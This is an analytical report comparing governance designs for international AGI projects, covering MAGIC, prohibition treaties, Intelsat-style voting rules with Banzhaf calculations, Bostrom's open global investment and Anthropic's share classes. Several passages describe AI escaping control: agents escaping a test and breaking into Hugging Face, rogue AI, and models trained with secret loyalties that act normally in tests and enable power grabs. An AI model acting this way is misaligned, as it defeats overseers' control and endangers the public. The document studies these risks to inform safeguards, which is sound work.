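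Scher guesses that making this research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. Even if he is right, governments would have to monitor perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, and that surveillance would be useful to a government planning a power grab.

### If it is too dangerous for others

An exclusive project stops everyone else from doing large training runs because they are dangerous, and then does them itself. Critics can reasonably ask why a run too dangerous for a company to do would be safe if a consortium did it.

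MAGIC's supporters can reply that the danger depends partly on the conditions under which AI is developed. A team with no competitors, in an isolated facility, can take its time and stop when something looks wrong. Miotti would let MAGIC build powerful systems only after its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it could do so safely.

This answers the worry about haste, but it doesn't help if nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Miotti conceded in the same paper that AI experts did not know how to demonstrate this kind of safety. Scher and colleagues think the science is too immature for anyone, including an international body, to proceed. In the urn example, exclusivity reduces the number of draws to one, but the chance that this draw is a misaligned system falls only if the consortium is willing to wait. The wait might last decades, which would be hard for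 an organisation whose staff had joined to build advanced AI and whose members expected a return. Miotti's rule also leaves part of the judgement to the same researchers, so it would be safer if the evidence had to convince people with no stake in continuing.

### No rivals to expose abuse

Hadshar and Davidson's worry about the loss of competitors applies even more strongly to a legal monopoly, because no new competitors could appear even if the project began to abuse its position. Forethought accepts that the concentration and abuse of power is a disadvantage of an international project compared with well-regulated private companies. MAGIC's secrecy rules would add to the problem, because staff could go to prison for disclosing classified information. A consortium could lessen this problem by copying the draft treaty of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which cancels any non-disclosure agreement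 that would stop a person from reporting a violation and offers whistleblowers asylum.

Defenders of exclusivity have two replies. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a small group of companies already makes the important decisions behind closed doors, and that joining MAGIC would at least give other governments some influence. MacAskill relies on the members of a coalition to check one another. His draft would give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, and forbid training the AI to be loyal to one country or person.

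Governments that distrust each other have a motive to look for abuse, but finding a secret loyalty in a model also requires people who have trained comparable ones. MacAskill's high limit would keep some of these people employed outside the project, while MAGIC's low limit would leave very few, who would fall further behind each year. Raising the limit would preserve more independent experts, but it would also allow more places where a rogue AI could emerge.

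### Prohibition without a project

In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis wrote that their aim was "not absolute prohibition". By September 2026 Miotti was arguing for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He says that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He rejects a global regulator and calls for a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it, partly through the West's control over the supply of chips. The article contains no plan for a joint project to build superintelligence later.

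Miotti defines superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. This ban would allow other AI development, so it is in principle narrower than MAGIC's. But officials would need a way to recognise a forbidden system before it existed, so they would again have the problem of choosing a proxy. On 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill along these lines, and Miotti reports that more than 70 parliamentarians soon called on the Prime Minister to adopt it. In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced legislation with a similar aim.

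The draft treaty of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would forbid anyone to train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or to use more than 10^23 FLOP on further training of an older one. People could keep using existing models, and there could be exceptions for applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The halt might last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include years of proven success in alignment research and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The treaty would therefore postpone a joint project until there is good evidence of safety, whereas MAGIC would set up the project first and seek that evidence through the project's own work.

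Waiting clearly helps guard against a power grab, because there would be no superintelligence to seize. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues admit that centralised chips and monitored researchers could still help an authoritarian government. They consider the present course worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their proposed treaty would give the United States and China great power over the world's computing, but each could veto the other's proposals.

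Prohibition is more fragile than a consortium if someone cheats. If a secret project came close to superintelligence, the countries that had obeyed the treaty would have no advanced project of their own, and their leaders might abandon the agreement and start racing. A consortium would already have a team and a secure site, and possibly a lead. But any member that seized the consortium would also get a head start.

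Delay weakens both kinds of ban. In August 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. But by June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, before any agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to check what existing models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones, and nobody yet knows how difficult that would be.

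## Voting shares and vetoes: the Intelsat design

An exclusive project needs a rule for making decisions, and the MAGIC proposal has none. MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, has a detailed one modelled on Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run the first global network of communications satellites. The United States was much stronger than the other members and could have built the network alone, but it agreed that some decisions would need their votes.

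### Intelsat's 1964 rules

The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in communications satellites but behind in the wider space race. It wanted a quick success that would win goodwill in developing countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States kept the negotiations out of the United Nations because it feared the Soviet Union would delay them and expected developing countries to demand one vote per nation. It bargained mainly with Western Europe, and insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan to counterbalance the Europeans.

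The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) set the percentage of the costs that each member paid, called its quota, and gave it the same percentage of the votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimated use, which they judged mainly from international telephone traffic. The United States received 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, which is probably an error, since the nineteen quotas add up to 100 only with 61.0.

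Later members could take at most 17 per cent between them, and everyone else's quota shrank in proportion. New members could therefore reduce the American share to 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6 per cent at the lowest. (Forethought's figure for this floor is 50.5.)

A committee of the members ran Intelsat. It had to try for unanimity, and if that failed it decided most matters by a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite system, the main budget categories, charges to users, launches and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States therefore needed partners with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. If the committee had not agreed within 60 days on the satellites, budgets, contracts or launches for the first global system, the required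 margin fell to 8.5 points.

These margins fit the quotas closely. Western Europe held 30.5 per cent of the votes, while Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5. A united Europe could therefore block important decisions for 60 days, after which the United States could pass some of them with the other three countries. But if one of Europe's largest members (Britain, France or West Germany) voted with those four, the decision passed at once. Britain had insisted that European countries be free to vote separately, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models.

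Europe's veto would also weaken as Intelsat grew, because the margins stayed fixed while the founders' quotas shrank. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, they and the three non-European allies could supply the 12.5 points without Europe. An AI project that expects to admit new members should work out whose veto each admission will remove before admitting them.

#### A company as manager

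A private American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), managed the satellites for the committee. According to COMSAT (1978), the company was formed in February 1963 under a law Congress passed in 1962. Telephone and telegraph carriers owned half its shares, the public owned the other half, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors.

COMSAT also signed the agreement for the United States and held the American votes, so the manager was the largest voter on the committee that supervised it. The agreement limited this conflict of interest by making COMSAT's pay one of the fourteen matters that needed partners' votes. The committee also had to approve any contract above $500,000.

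COMSAT contracted out the development work. It had to seek the best equipment at the best price, and could favour suppliers in proportion to their countries' quotas only when bids were comparable. Members could use inventions from the work in Intelsat equipment without paying royalties, but this right did not cover launch rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. The United States therefore shared a commercial technology but withheld the part with the greatest military value. Separating commercial from military uses would be much harder with advanced AI, because the same model might write business software and plan a cyberattack.

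Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, five years after its founding. Forethought reports that members made most decisions unanimously. The vetoes may have forced the United States to compromise before anyone voted, or the United States may have had few serious disagreements with its allies. Either could explain the unanimous votes, so they are weak evidence of how well the vetoes would have worked in a serious conflict.

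### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's version, "Intelsat for AGI", would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because they are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could invest but would not be a founder, since its exclusion might make it easier for China to join. China could also invest, but MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

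| Holder | Share of equity | Does it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| States in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Other states, companies and individuals that buy shares | 23% | States only |

States in good standing are non-members that keep to the project's rules. Half of their 10 per cent share would be divided equally between countries and half according to population. The draft treaty ties votes to equity, which suggests that this share carries votes, but it also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that it doesn't.

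Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and the eight smaller founders would together owe $150 billion of that. Intelsat's founders planned for total costs of $200 million. If costs rose above that, a member could refuse to pay more than its share of the original $200 million, and others could take up the unpaid share and the votes that went with it. If an AI project copied this rule, US allies might start with meaningful voting power and lose it as training became more expensive.

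A board of governors would represent every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment. A simple majority of votes would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving allies real influence over only a few decisions makes the United States more likely to accept the plan and the project less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

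Much therefore depends on which decisions count as major. MacAskill's draft treaty lists

- the choice of the company that develops the AI,
- limits on the AI's written specification, for example a ban on loyalty to one country or person,
- the deployment of a model and the release of its weights,
- the transfer of intellectual property to private companies,
- the exclusion of a willing member and the judgement that a state is in good standing,
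- enforcement of the project's rules and amendments to the treaty.

The specification may matter most because it determines whose orders the AI obeys between votes. A majority that could rewrite it might be able to direct the AI without winning any later vote.

The list does not include starting a training run, setting the budget, appointing the project's leaders or changing the limit on training outside the project. The United States could therefore tighten that limit alone. A separate clause requires a two-thirds vote on a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties the development of stronger models to safety measures. The policy could make large training runs conditional on allied consent, but the draft does not require this.

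It is also unclear whether "deployment" includes use inside the project. It should, because a project could gain enormous power by using its best model for AI research without releasing it. Internal use can also go wrong, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

Somebody must also decide whether a disputed matter belongs on the list. If a simple majority decides, the United States can reclassify a major decision as an ordinary one. Under Intelsat's later rules, according to Forethought, the chairman ruled on such disputes and the board needed a two-thirds majority to overrule him. A neutral panel would be safer still for an AI project, as long as the United States did not appoint it.

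### Who can block a decision

A major decision needs the support of two-thirds of the nine founders, which is six, so any four can block it. The four chip-making countries could block one together, but only if none of them changed sides. The Five Eyes countries could not pass one alone, because they would be one founder short. The United States could always block one by itself, since no group can reach two-thirds of the votes without it.

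Whether the United States also needs anyone else's votes depends on which shares count towards the total. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent and the project excluded non-voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. It would also hold 67.5 per cent before the project sold any of the 23 per cent, unless unsold shares counted. MacAskill wants to sell the 23 per cent in stages, so the United States could start with this advantage.

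| Which equity votes | American share of the votes | Further votes needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10% for states in good standing | 57.8% | 8.9 points |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% | None |

In the last two cases, the founders' condition is the only check on the United States. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes this condition, but the draft treaty in his appendix omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that draft, the United States could in these cases release the weights or change the AI's specification without the support of any ally. It could also amend the treaty alone, whereas CERN's members can amend their convention only unanimously.

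Two rules from Intelsat could repair the text. The first requires the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's vote by a fixed margin, which no member can achieve alone, whatever its share. The second sets one threshold for states and another for votes. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the renegotiated treaty that replaced the 1964 rules, came into force only after two-thirds of the existing member states, holding at least two-thirds of the quotas, had accepted it.

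Counting non-voting shares in the total would also stop the United States from passing major decisions alone, but it could give even very small founders a veto. If only the founders could vote and major decisions required two-thirds of all equity, the founders would have 67 points and need 66.7, so any founder with more than a third of a point could block every major decision.

If all equity votes, everyone outside the founding group holds 33 per cent, just short of the amount needed to block a decision. The nine founders could therefore outvote everyone else whenever they agreed. If a founder with more than a third of a percentage point of the vote objected, the outsiders could block the decision with its help.

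### Measuring voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its influence. With 52 per cent of the votes under majority rule, the United States decides every result, whatever the other members do. The Banzhaf index measures a member's influence as the probability that its vote changes the result when every other member votes yes or no at random.

If the United States can pass the two-thirds test alone, a major decision under the founders' condition needs its vote and those of at least five of the eight other founders. Those eight can vote in 2^8 = 256 ways, of which 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93 contain at least five votes in favour. The American vote is therefore decisive in 93/256 of cases, about 36 per cent. Each of the other founders is decisive when the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven vote yes, which happens in 35/256 of cases, about 14 per cent.

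The table compares this result with the results under other rules. The last two rows show a project in which each founder has one vote and a project under the UN Security Council, where a decision needs nine of fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members.

| Rule | Chance of passing | Power of the United States | Power of each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI, ordinary decision | 50% | 100% | 0% |
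| Major decision, draft treaty text, United States above two-thirds | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Major decision with the founders' condition | 18% | 36% | 14% for each founder |
| Six of nine founders, one vote each | 25% | 22% | 22% |
| UN Security Council | 2.6% | 5.2% | 5.2% permanent, 0.5% rotating |

The founders' condition changes the distribution of power far more than any plausible adjustment to the equity shares would. It is also close to one state, one vote, since New Zealand's agreement counts as much as Japan's. Its absence from the draft treaty is therefore a serious defect.

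The index also shows the effect of Intelsat's 60-day rule when the United States, Western Europe, and the group of Canada, Australia and Japan are treated as three blocs. During the first 60 days, the United States and Europe each had a power of 50 per cent and the third bloc had none. After that, for decisions to which the lower margin applied, American power rose to 75 per cent and each of the other blocs had 25 per cent. Delay therefore helped the United States, and its negotiating partners knew this in advance.

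The index assumes that governments vote at random, but several of the founders depend on the United States for their defence. Five of them are therefore probably more likely to side with it than the index assumes, and four are less likely to resist a determined President. The index measures the power that the rules give each government, and allied governments might not use all of theirs.

### One state, one vote and the UN alternative

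Weighted votes are hard to defend as fair to the billions of people outside the founding countries. MacAskill accepts that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any international control over AGI. Forethought cites the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, as a warning. The United States wanted weighted votes there, did not get them and stayed out.

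Forethought also objects in principle to giving each country one vote, because around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country might take over the project after AGI by rapidly increasing its population, for example by creating digital citizens. Forethought therefore prefers voting weights fixed in advance, but admits that these could become very disproportionate as populations change.

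It adds that going from one dictator to 100 million represented people matters much more than going from there to all of humanity, because the first step multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million and the second by less than 100. This is a reasonable argument for preferring a coalition to a dictatorship, but a much weaker argument that the excluded majority should be content, since a coalition can represent its own citizens democratically and still ignore everyone else.

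A UN-led project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, which could reduce the danger of a race or a war. But MacAskill thinks it is less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian states, and could end in stalemate in the Security Council. A UN project with real authority would probably have to go through the Council, at least to enforce its rules, because the Council's decisions bind all UN members, while resolutions of the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, do not.

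In a short history of the UN Charter, van der Merwe and Hadshar conclude that some veto for the great powers was almost inevitable, because both the US Congress and Stalin insisted on one. Its scope was less certain. The veto does not apply to procedural matters, but within a couple of years the Soviet Union was using it on questions that had little to do with war and peace, such as the admission of new members. They also blame a Soviet veto for the 1946 failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. An AI project's list of major decisions could expand in the same way if the members stopped trusting each other.

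ITER, the international fusion experiment, is a middle option between a UN body and a Western coalition. Its members include the United States, China and Russia. According to Forethought, the EU has about 46 per cent of the votes and each of the other six members has about 9, but many important matters, including the budget and new members, need unanimity. Rivals can evidently share a large technical project when each keeps a veto over important decisions. But a fusion reactor would not give one of them a sudden military advantage, and slow decisions, which are tolerable at ITER, would be dangerous in a project whose models might improve within weeks.

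### Votes to start and votes to stop

Every veto protects the status quo. If the project has trained a model but not released it, a veto on release is a safeguard. Once the model is running and starts to behave dangerously, a veto on stopping it allows the danger to continue.

MacAskill's draft treats both kinds of decision alike. Enforcing the treaty requires two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block enforcement against itself. Under the founders' condition, so could any state that persuaded three other founders. The Security Council has a worse version of this defect, since any one of its five permanent members could keep a dangerous system running.

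A safer rule would require more votes to start a model than to stop one. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous and each of nine founders has an independent 60 per cent chance of recognising the danger. If six must agree to stop it, they will do so only 48 per cent of the time. If three are enough, the chance rises to 97 per cent. Letting any one founder stop the model would almost guarantee that a dangerous model is stopped, but if each founder had a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, the project would stop needlessly 37 per cent of the time. Requiring three would reduce that to below 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the founders' judgments would not be fully independent, because governments that share intelligence would tend to make the same mistakes. But the calculation shows why six of nine is a poor rule for an emergency.

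With a low threshold for halting the project, three founders could threaten a halt to win money or access, and a member with a rival project at home might support one just to cause delay. The treaty could reduce this risk by making each halt expire after a few weeks unless a larger group renewed it.

Another option comes from the World Trade Organization, where a final ruling in a dispute takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, according to Forethought. An AI project could apply a similar rule to an inspector's order to stop, perhaps requiring slightly less than unanimity to overturn it. Approval for a training run could also expire automatically, so that the run would end if the board deadlocked.

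MacAskill would give the leaders of the founding countries shutdown switches, which partly separate the power to stop work from the power to start it. Even without the switches, the United States could quickly halt ordinary work under his voting rules, because it would have a simple majority. That would help against a rogue AI if Washington recognised the danger, but not against a power grab by Washington.

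### When the strongest member ignores the result

The United States was Intelsat's dominant member and controlled much of the hardware. It had a monopoly on launch rockets, and COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the members signed their agreement. But the network could not work without the other members. Forethought notes that foreign countries had to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them, and that an international body had to reserve the radio frequencies. If the American government had ignored the votes, it would still have had its satellites, but it would have been unable to reach many of the people they were meant to serve. This dependence helps explain why the United States later accepted a renegotiated treaty that capped its vote at 40 per cent.

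A finished AI model would depend much less on the allies. The United States needs foreign equipment and factories to make advanced chips, especially Dutch machines and Taiwanese plants. But chips already in American data centres keep working if the suppliers stop deliveries. The allies' bargaining power therefore falls from its peak as the project acquires chips and trains models, and is weakest when they might need it to stop the United States from taking over.

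MacAskill would place half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. That would make a takeover harder but wouldn't prevent it. He wants training runs three to ten times larger than any that would otherwise happen. If the project's total compute grew in the same proportion, the American half alone would be one and a half to five times what a separate effort would have used. If the Americans could copy the weights, they could run the models on that half.

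Forethought's study of Intelsat leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill relies on technical controls rather than votes to restrain such a member. Besides the shutdown switches, he proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the nine founders so that no one could use them unless six agreed. The founders could then limit what the United States did with the hardware as well as what it could win in a vote, but only if the encryption worked and no usable copy of the weights existed elsewhere.

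## Private companies with worldwide shareholders

MacAskill's plan depends on nine governments signing a treaty and investing together. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a way to give other countries a stake without creating a new organisation. Private companies would build AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Bostrom describes this as an improved version of the present arrangement. He is not very confident in it, but wants people to compare it with the alternatives, and thinks its main value may be as an argument against nationalising AI companies.

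### One company or several

Under Bostrom's model, a company would sell shares to investors in many countries, including rivals of its host state, perhaps with a cap of 20 per cent for any one country. It would have stronger internal controls than most large companies, and its board would meet more often. The host government would set safety rules, and could block a product or halt work on more advanced models. It would also promise not to seize the company from its owners, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make seizure harder, the company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad.

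The model has two variants. In what Bostrom calls OGI-1, the government backs a single lead company. It could subsidise that company, restrict competitors' access to chips, refuse to license anyone else and waive competition law so that the company could buy its rivals. This would create a consolidated project under private ownership. In OGI-N, several companies compete without this help, much as they do now.

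Wide shareholding still leaves a choice between a race and a monopoly, and Bostrom does not take a side. If AGI turns out to be much like earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and better value for customers. If AGI could escape human control, the leading developer may need to stop and test its safeguards, which is hard with competitors close behind.

### The comparison with government projects

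Bostrom compares his model with three kinds of government project. One is a national project like the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The other two are joint projects modelled on CERN and Intelsat.

| Criterion | Open global investment | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to today's AI companies | High, because they keep their business | Low | Low | Low, though they might get contracts |
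| Funding | Mostly private investors | One government | Member governments | Member governments |
| Legal basis | Company and property law | National government | Treaty | Treaty |
| Who shares the profits | Shareholders and the states that tax them | One country | Member states | Member states, perhaps free of US tax |
| Stops rival projects by itself? | No | No | No | No |

Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than a national project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. A project owned only by Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, would score 0.96 if they all had equal shares. But he does not make the same calculation for the joint projects. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have a little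 over 9 per cent of the world's population. If all their citizens had equal stakes, that project would score about 0.91, which is within Bostrom's range for worldwide share ownership.

Bostrom's main argument about the concentration of power is that a company and its government can each refuse to go ahead, whereas a national project needs only the government's approval. A listed company also has to disclose more than a secret programme does. Few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became President.

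The legal argument is that shareholders' property rights last longer than promises between governments. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and it cut Britain off from atomic technology in 1946 despite a wartime agreement. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. This protects investors' money better than their influence, because shareholders who have been compensated no longer have a vote. The argument also applies less well to China, where property rights are weaker. Bostrom replies that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable.

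He concedes that an official partnership between governments might seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and that China might be more willing to close its own projects for a joint body than for an American firm. But a CERN-like laboratory with staff from all over the world would struggle to keep its discoveries secret.

Bostrom thinks his model suits a world in which AGI may arrive soon, because the companies, their staff and the relevant law already exist. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a comparison that mixes Bostrom's views with its author's own judgement, estimates that the model would take months to set up and that the government projects would take years. A stock-market listing can happen quickly. Anthropic filed its paperwork in June 2026 and listed in November, whereas CERN's treaty took years. The rest of the model would take longer, because a binding promise not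 to expropriate a company would need legislation or a treaty, and the government would need skilled people to supervise the company.

### Income without control

A share can give its holder a claim on a company's profits, a vote on its decisions, or both. Anthropic's listing, the largest on record, separated the two almost completely. According to Anthropic (2026), the sale comprised 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares, of which the public could buy only Class A.

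| Class | Holder | Income | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | Yes | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | No general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A vote on limited matters |
| F | The seven founders' joint company | No | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| T | An independent trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

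Amazon and Google together own 28.4 per cent of the capital through Class N shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, so they have a very large claim on profits but no general vote. The founders' special share gives them a large vote without a large claim on profits. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the founders' voting power does not depend on their economic stake and that new shares will not dilute it. The Intelsat agreement, by contrast, let new members reduce the American share of the votes.

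Suppose that the citizens of one country own 3 per cent of a company with these rules, that all their shares are Class A, and that the company has issued no Class N shares. If it pays out $100 billion in dividends, they receive $3 billion before tax. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, all Class A shares together carry 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so the country's citizens have

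3% × 49.9% ≈ 1.5%

of the votes. The published figures for Anthropic's founders fit this calculation. Each founder's personal holding is 3.2 per cent of Class A and carries 1.6 per cent of the total vote, as Financial Express reports.

The country's citizens cannot change the result of any general vote, even if every other Class A shareholder agrees with them, because the founders' special share is a majority by itself. Their power in general votes is therefore zero on the Banzhaf index, like that of US allies in an ordinary vote under Intelsat for AGI, though they have some influence elsewhere.

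| Decision | Who decides | What the 3 per cent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing most of the board | The trust | Nothing |
| Choosing the other directors | The founders | Vote without affecting the result |
| Shareholder approval of a merger | The founders | Vote without affecting the result |
| Training or releasing a model | Managers, under the board | No vote |
| Reducing the rights of Class A shares | Often Class A holders in a separate vote, under Delaware law | Cast 3 per cent of a vote that could be close |
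| Enforcing the company's public mission | A court | Sue, if the company is a public benefit corporation |
| Selling the shares | Each owner | Decide alone |

The directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must balance profit against a stated public purpose. However, a lawsuit to enforce that duty could take years, and a dangerous model might need to be stopped within hours.

The country's government might not control even the 1.5 per cent. Its citizens would vote separately, and many would own their shares through funds whose managers vote on their behalf. Three American fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large companies in the S&P 500. If a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a state, held the shares instead, it could cast the votes as a block. But the US committee that reviews foreign investment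 can limit foreign owners' votes and their access to information.

Bostrom says that both income and votes should ideally be widely spread, but his example could produce the same result as Anthropic's rules. His Class A shares have one vote each. His Class C shares, which he suggests could go to "key parties" as founder shares, have 1,000. If one share in a thousand were Class C and the rest Class A, the Class C owners would hold a narrow majority of the votes.

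He also describes Class B shares, which would carry ten votes each and which only citizens of countries that accept a responsible AI framework could buy. If our example country held its 3 per cent in Class B and everyone else held Class A, it would have about 24 per cent of the votes. So a country's influence would depend much more on which class of share it could buy than on how much it invested.

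Special founder shares also undermine the comparison of inequality. If founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes and the rest are spread like share ownership worldwide, the Gini coefficient for votes is

1 − 0.499 × (1 − *G*),

where *G* is Bostrom's 0.90 to 0.92. The result is 0.95 to 0.96, about the same as for the American national project. It still understates the inequality, because the founders' majority decides every general vote. Algon's comparison rates the concentration of power as low in OGI-1 and very low in OGI-N, but neither rating fits companies with shares like these.

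Shareholders without a majority can still have influence when a company needs their money. Anthropic has about $230 billion in cash and has indicated that it probably won't sell more shares for the foreseeable future, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). If investors sold their shares in protest, the price would fall and employees with shares would lose money, but the company would keep the money it had raised. It depends more on its lenders and its computing suppliers, to which it has committed about $900 billion, than on its shareholders. Google and Nvidia are both suppliers and investors, and probably have more influence as suppliers.

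A public listing does not guarantee wide ownership either. Individual investors received 15 per cent of the Anthropic offering, and about half of the institutions that applied received nothing. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*.

### Who stops the company

Critics of Bostrom's paper say that it treats AGI mainly as a problem of sharing wealth, when the greater danger is that whoever controls AGI could escape every check. Shareholders may be richer under his model but still unable to stop a takeover. One commenter asked what would prevent a company from trying to take over the world with its AGI, or an AGI from trying by itself. Another feared that the company would become too powerful for anyone to replace the temporary arrangement later.

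Forethought also argues that nobody has designed corporate governance to restrain political power, or tested whether it can. It says a chief executive could outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or ignore them once AGI existed. Even if the shareholders kept control, they would probably represent only a small part of society.

Others object to who would receive the wealth. Wei Dai argues that the model rewards founders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. He says he turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to add to that risk. Bostrom answers that governments should be reluctant to confiscate gains made under the existing rules. They could still tax the largest fortunes more, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion.

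Bostrom replies that governments would prevent takeovers by regulating the companies. They could inspect a company closely for signs of a power grab, place officials inside it or enter into a formal partnership with it. A dangerous system would then have to get past both the company and the government. He accepts that his model offers no special protection against a rogue AI, but says that the other models don't either. He adds that officials running a government laboratory might also try to seize power.

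The reply works only if the government notices the danger in time. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly, so he suggests holding regular meetings with a government task force and placing officials inside the company. Even those officials might miss something important, as OpenAI's own leaders did before the Hugging Face incident.

The government would also have to be willing to act against a company in which its supporters, and perhaps its own members, had invested. Bostrom wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will oppose expropriation, and he lists lobbying among the company's defences. But a safety order that delayed a profitable model would cost the same people money. A commenter on his paper argued similarly that Anthropic's investors could lose a lot of money by criticising the company or supporting strict regulation.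 Wide ownership could therefore weaken the regulation that Bostrom relies on to prevent a takeover.

Forethought considers a private company less likely than a government project to become a world government because its own state can take it over. This reasoning also conflicts with Bostrom's model, which would make such a takeover as difficult and costly as possible. The government could still ban a product or stop development, but a company attempting a coup might ignore those orders, and the government might then have to seize its data centres.

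Protecting investors' income more strongly than their control could reduce this conflict. The government could promise full compensation but keep the power to suspend a company's managers and take charge of its computers in an emergency, subject to court review. Investors who mainly wanted a return would lose little. But this power would give the government a legal way to capture the project, and its leaders might invent an emergency in order to use it.

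Bostrom's two vetoes also provide little protection if the company's leaders and the government want the same thing. A President and a chief executive who agreed to use AGI against their opponents would control both vetoes, leaving foreign shareholders with none. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough of those governments sent regular signals. If this worked, they could stop the company even though they could never win a shareholder vote against it.

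## Oversight boards, auditors and limits on whom the AI obeys

Member governments and shareholders see little of a project's daily work. The people who run it decide what the AI learns and who may use it, and a few of them could use that control to seize power. A project can guard against this by giving independent people the power to block its leaders, and by training the AI to refuse certain orders.

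### How a few insiders could take over

Seizing a country has so far required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers had to follow orders and officials had to keep the ministries running, and some coups failed because too many of them refused. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, with Lukas Finnveden, published a Forethought report on how AI could remove the need for this cooperation.

One route to a power grab is to replace the people who might refuse illegal orders. A government could openly hand much of its military and administrative work to AI systems that obey the head of state, and each replacement would remove a person who could have refused. The proposed remedy is that AI in such posts should obey the law instead of an individual, and that no single person should command all of it.

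Secret loyalties are another route to a power grab. A project's leader, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to serve him while it behaves normally in tests. The model would help train its successors and pass the loyalty on. Ministries and armed forces would then adopt these models, and the loyalty would stay dormant until the person who planted it needed it. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for such loyalties and making internal security strong enough that even senior staff cannot alter a model unnoticed.

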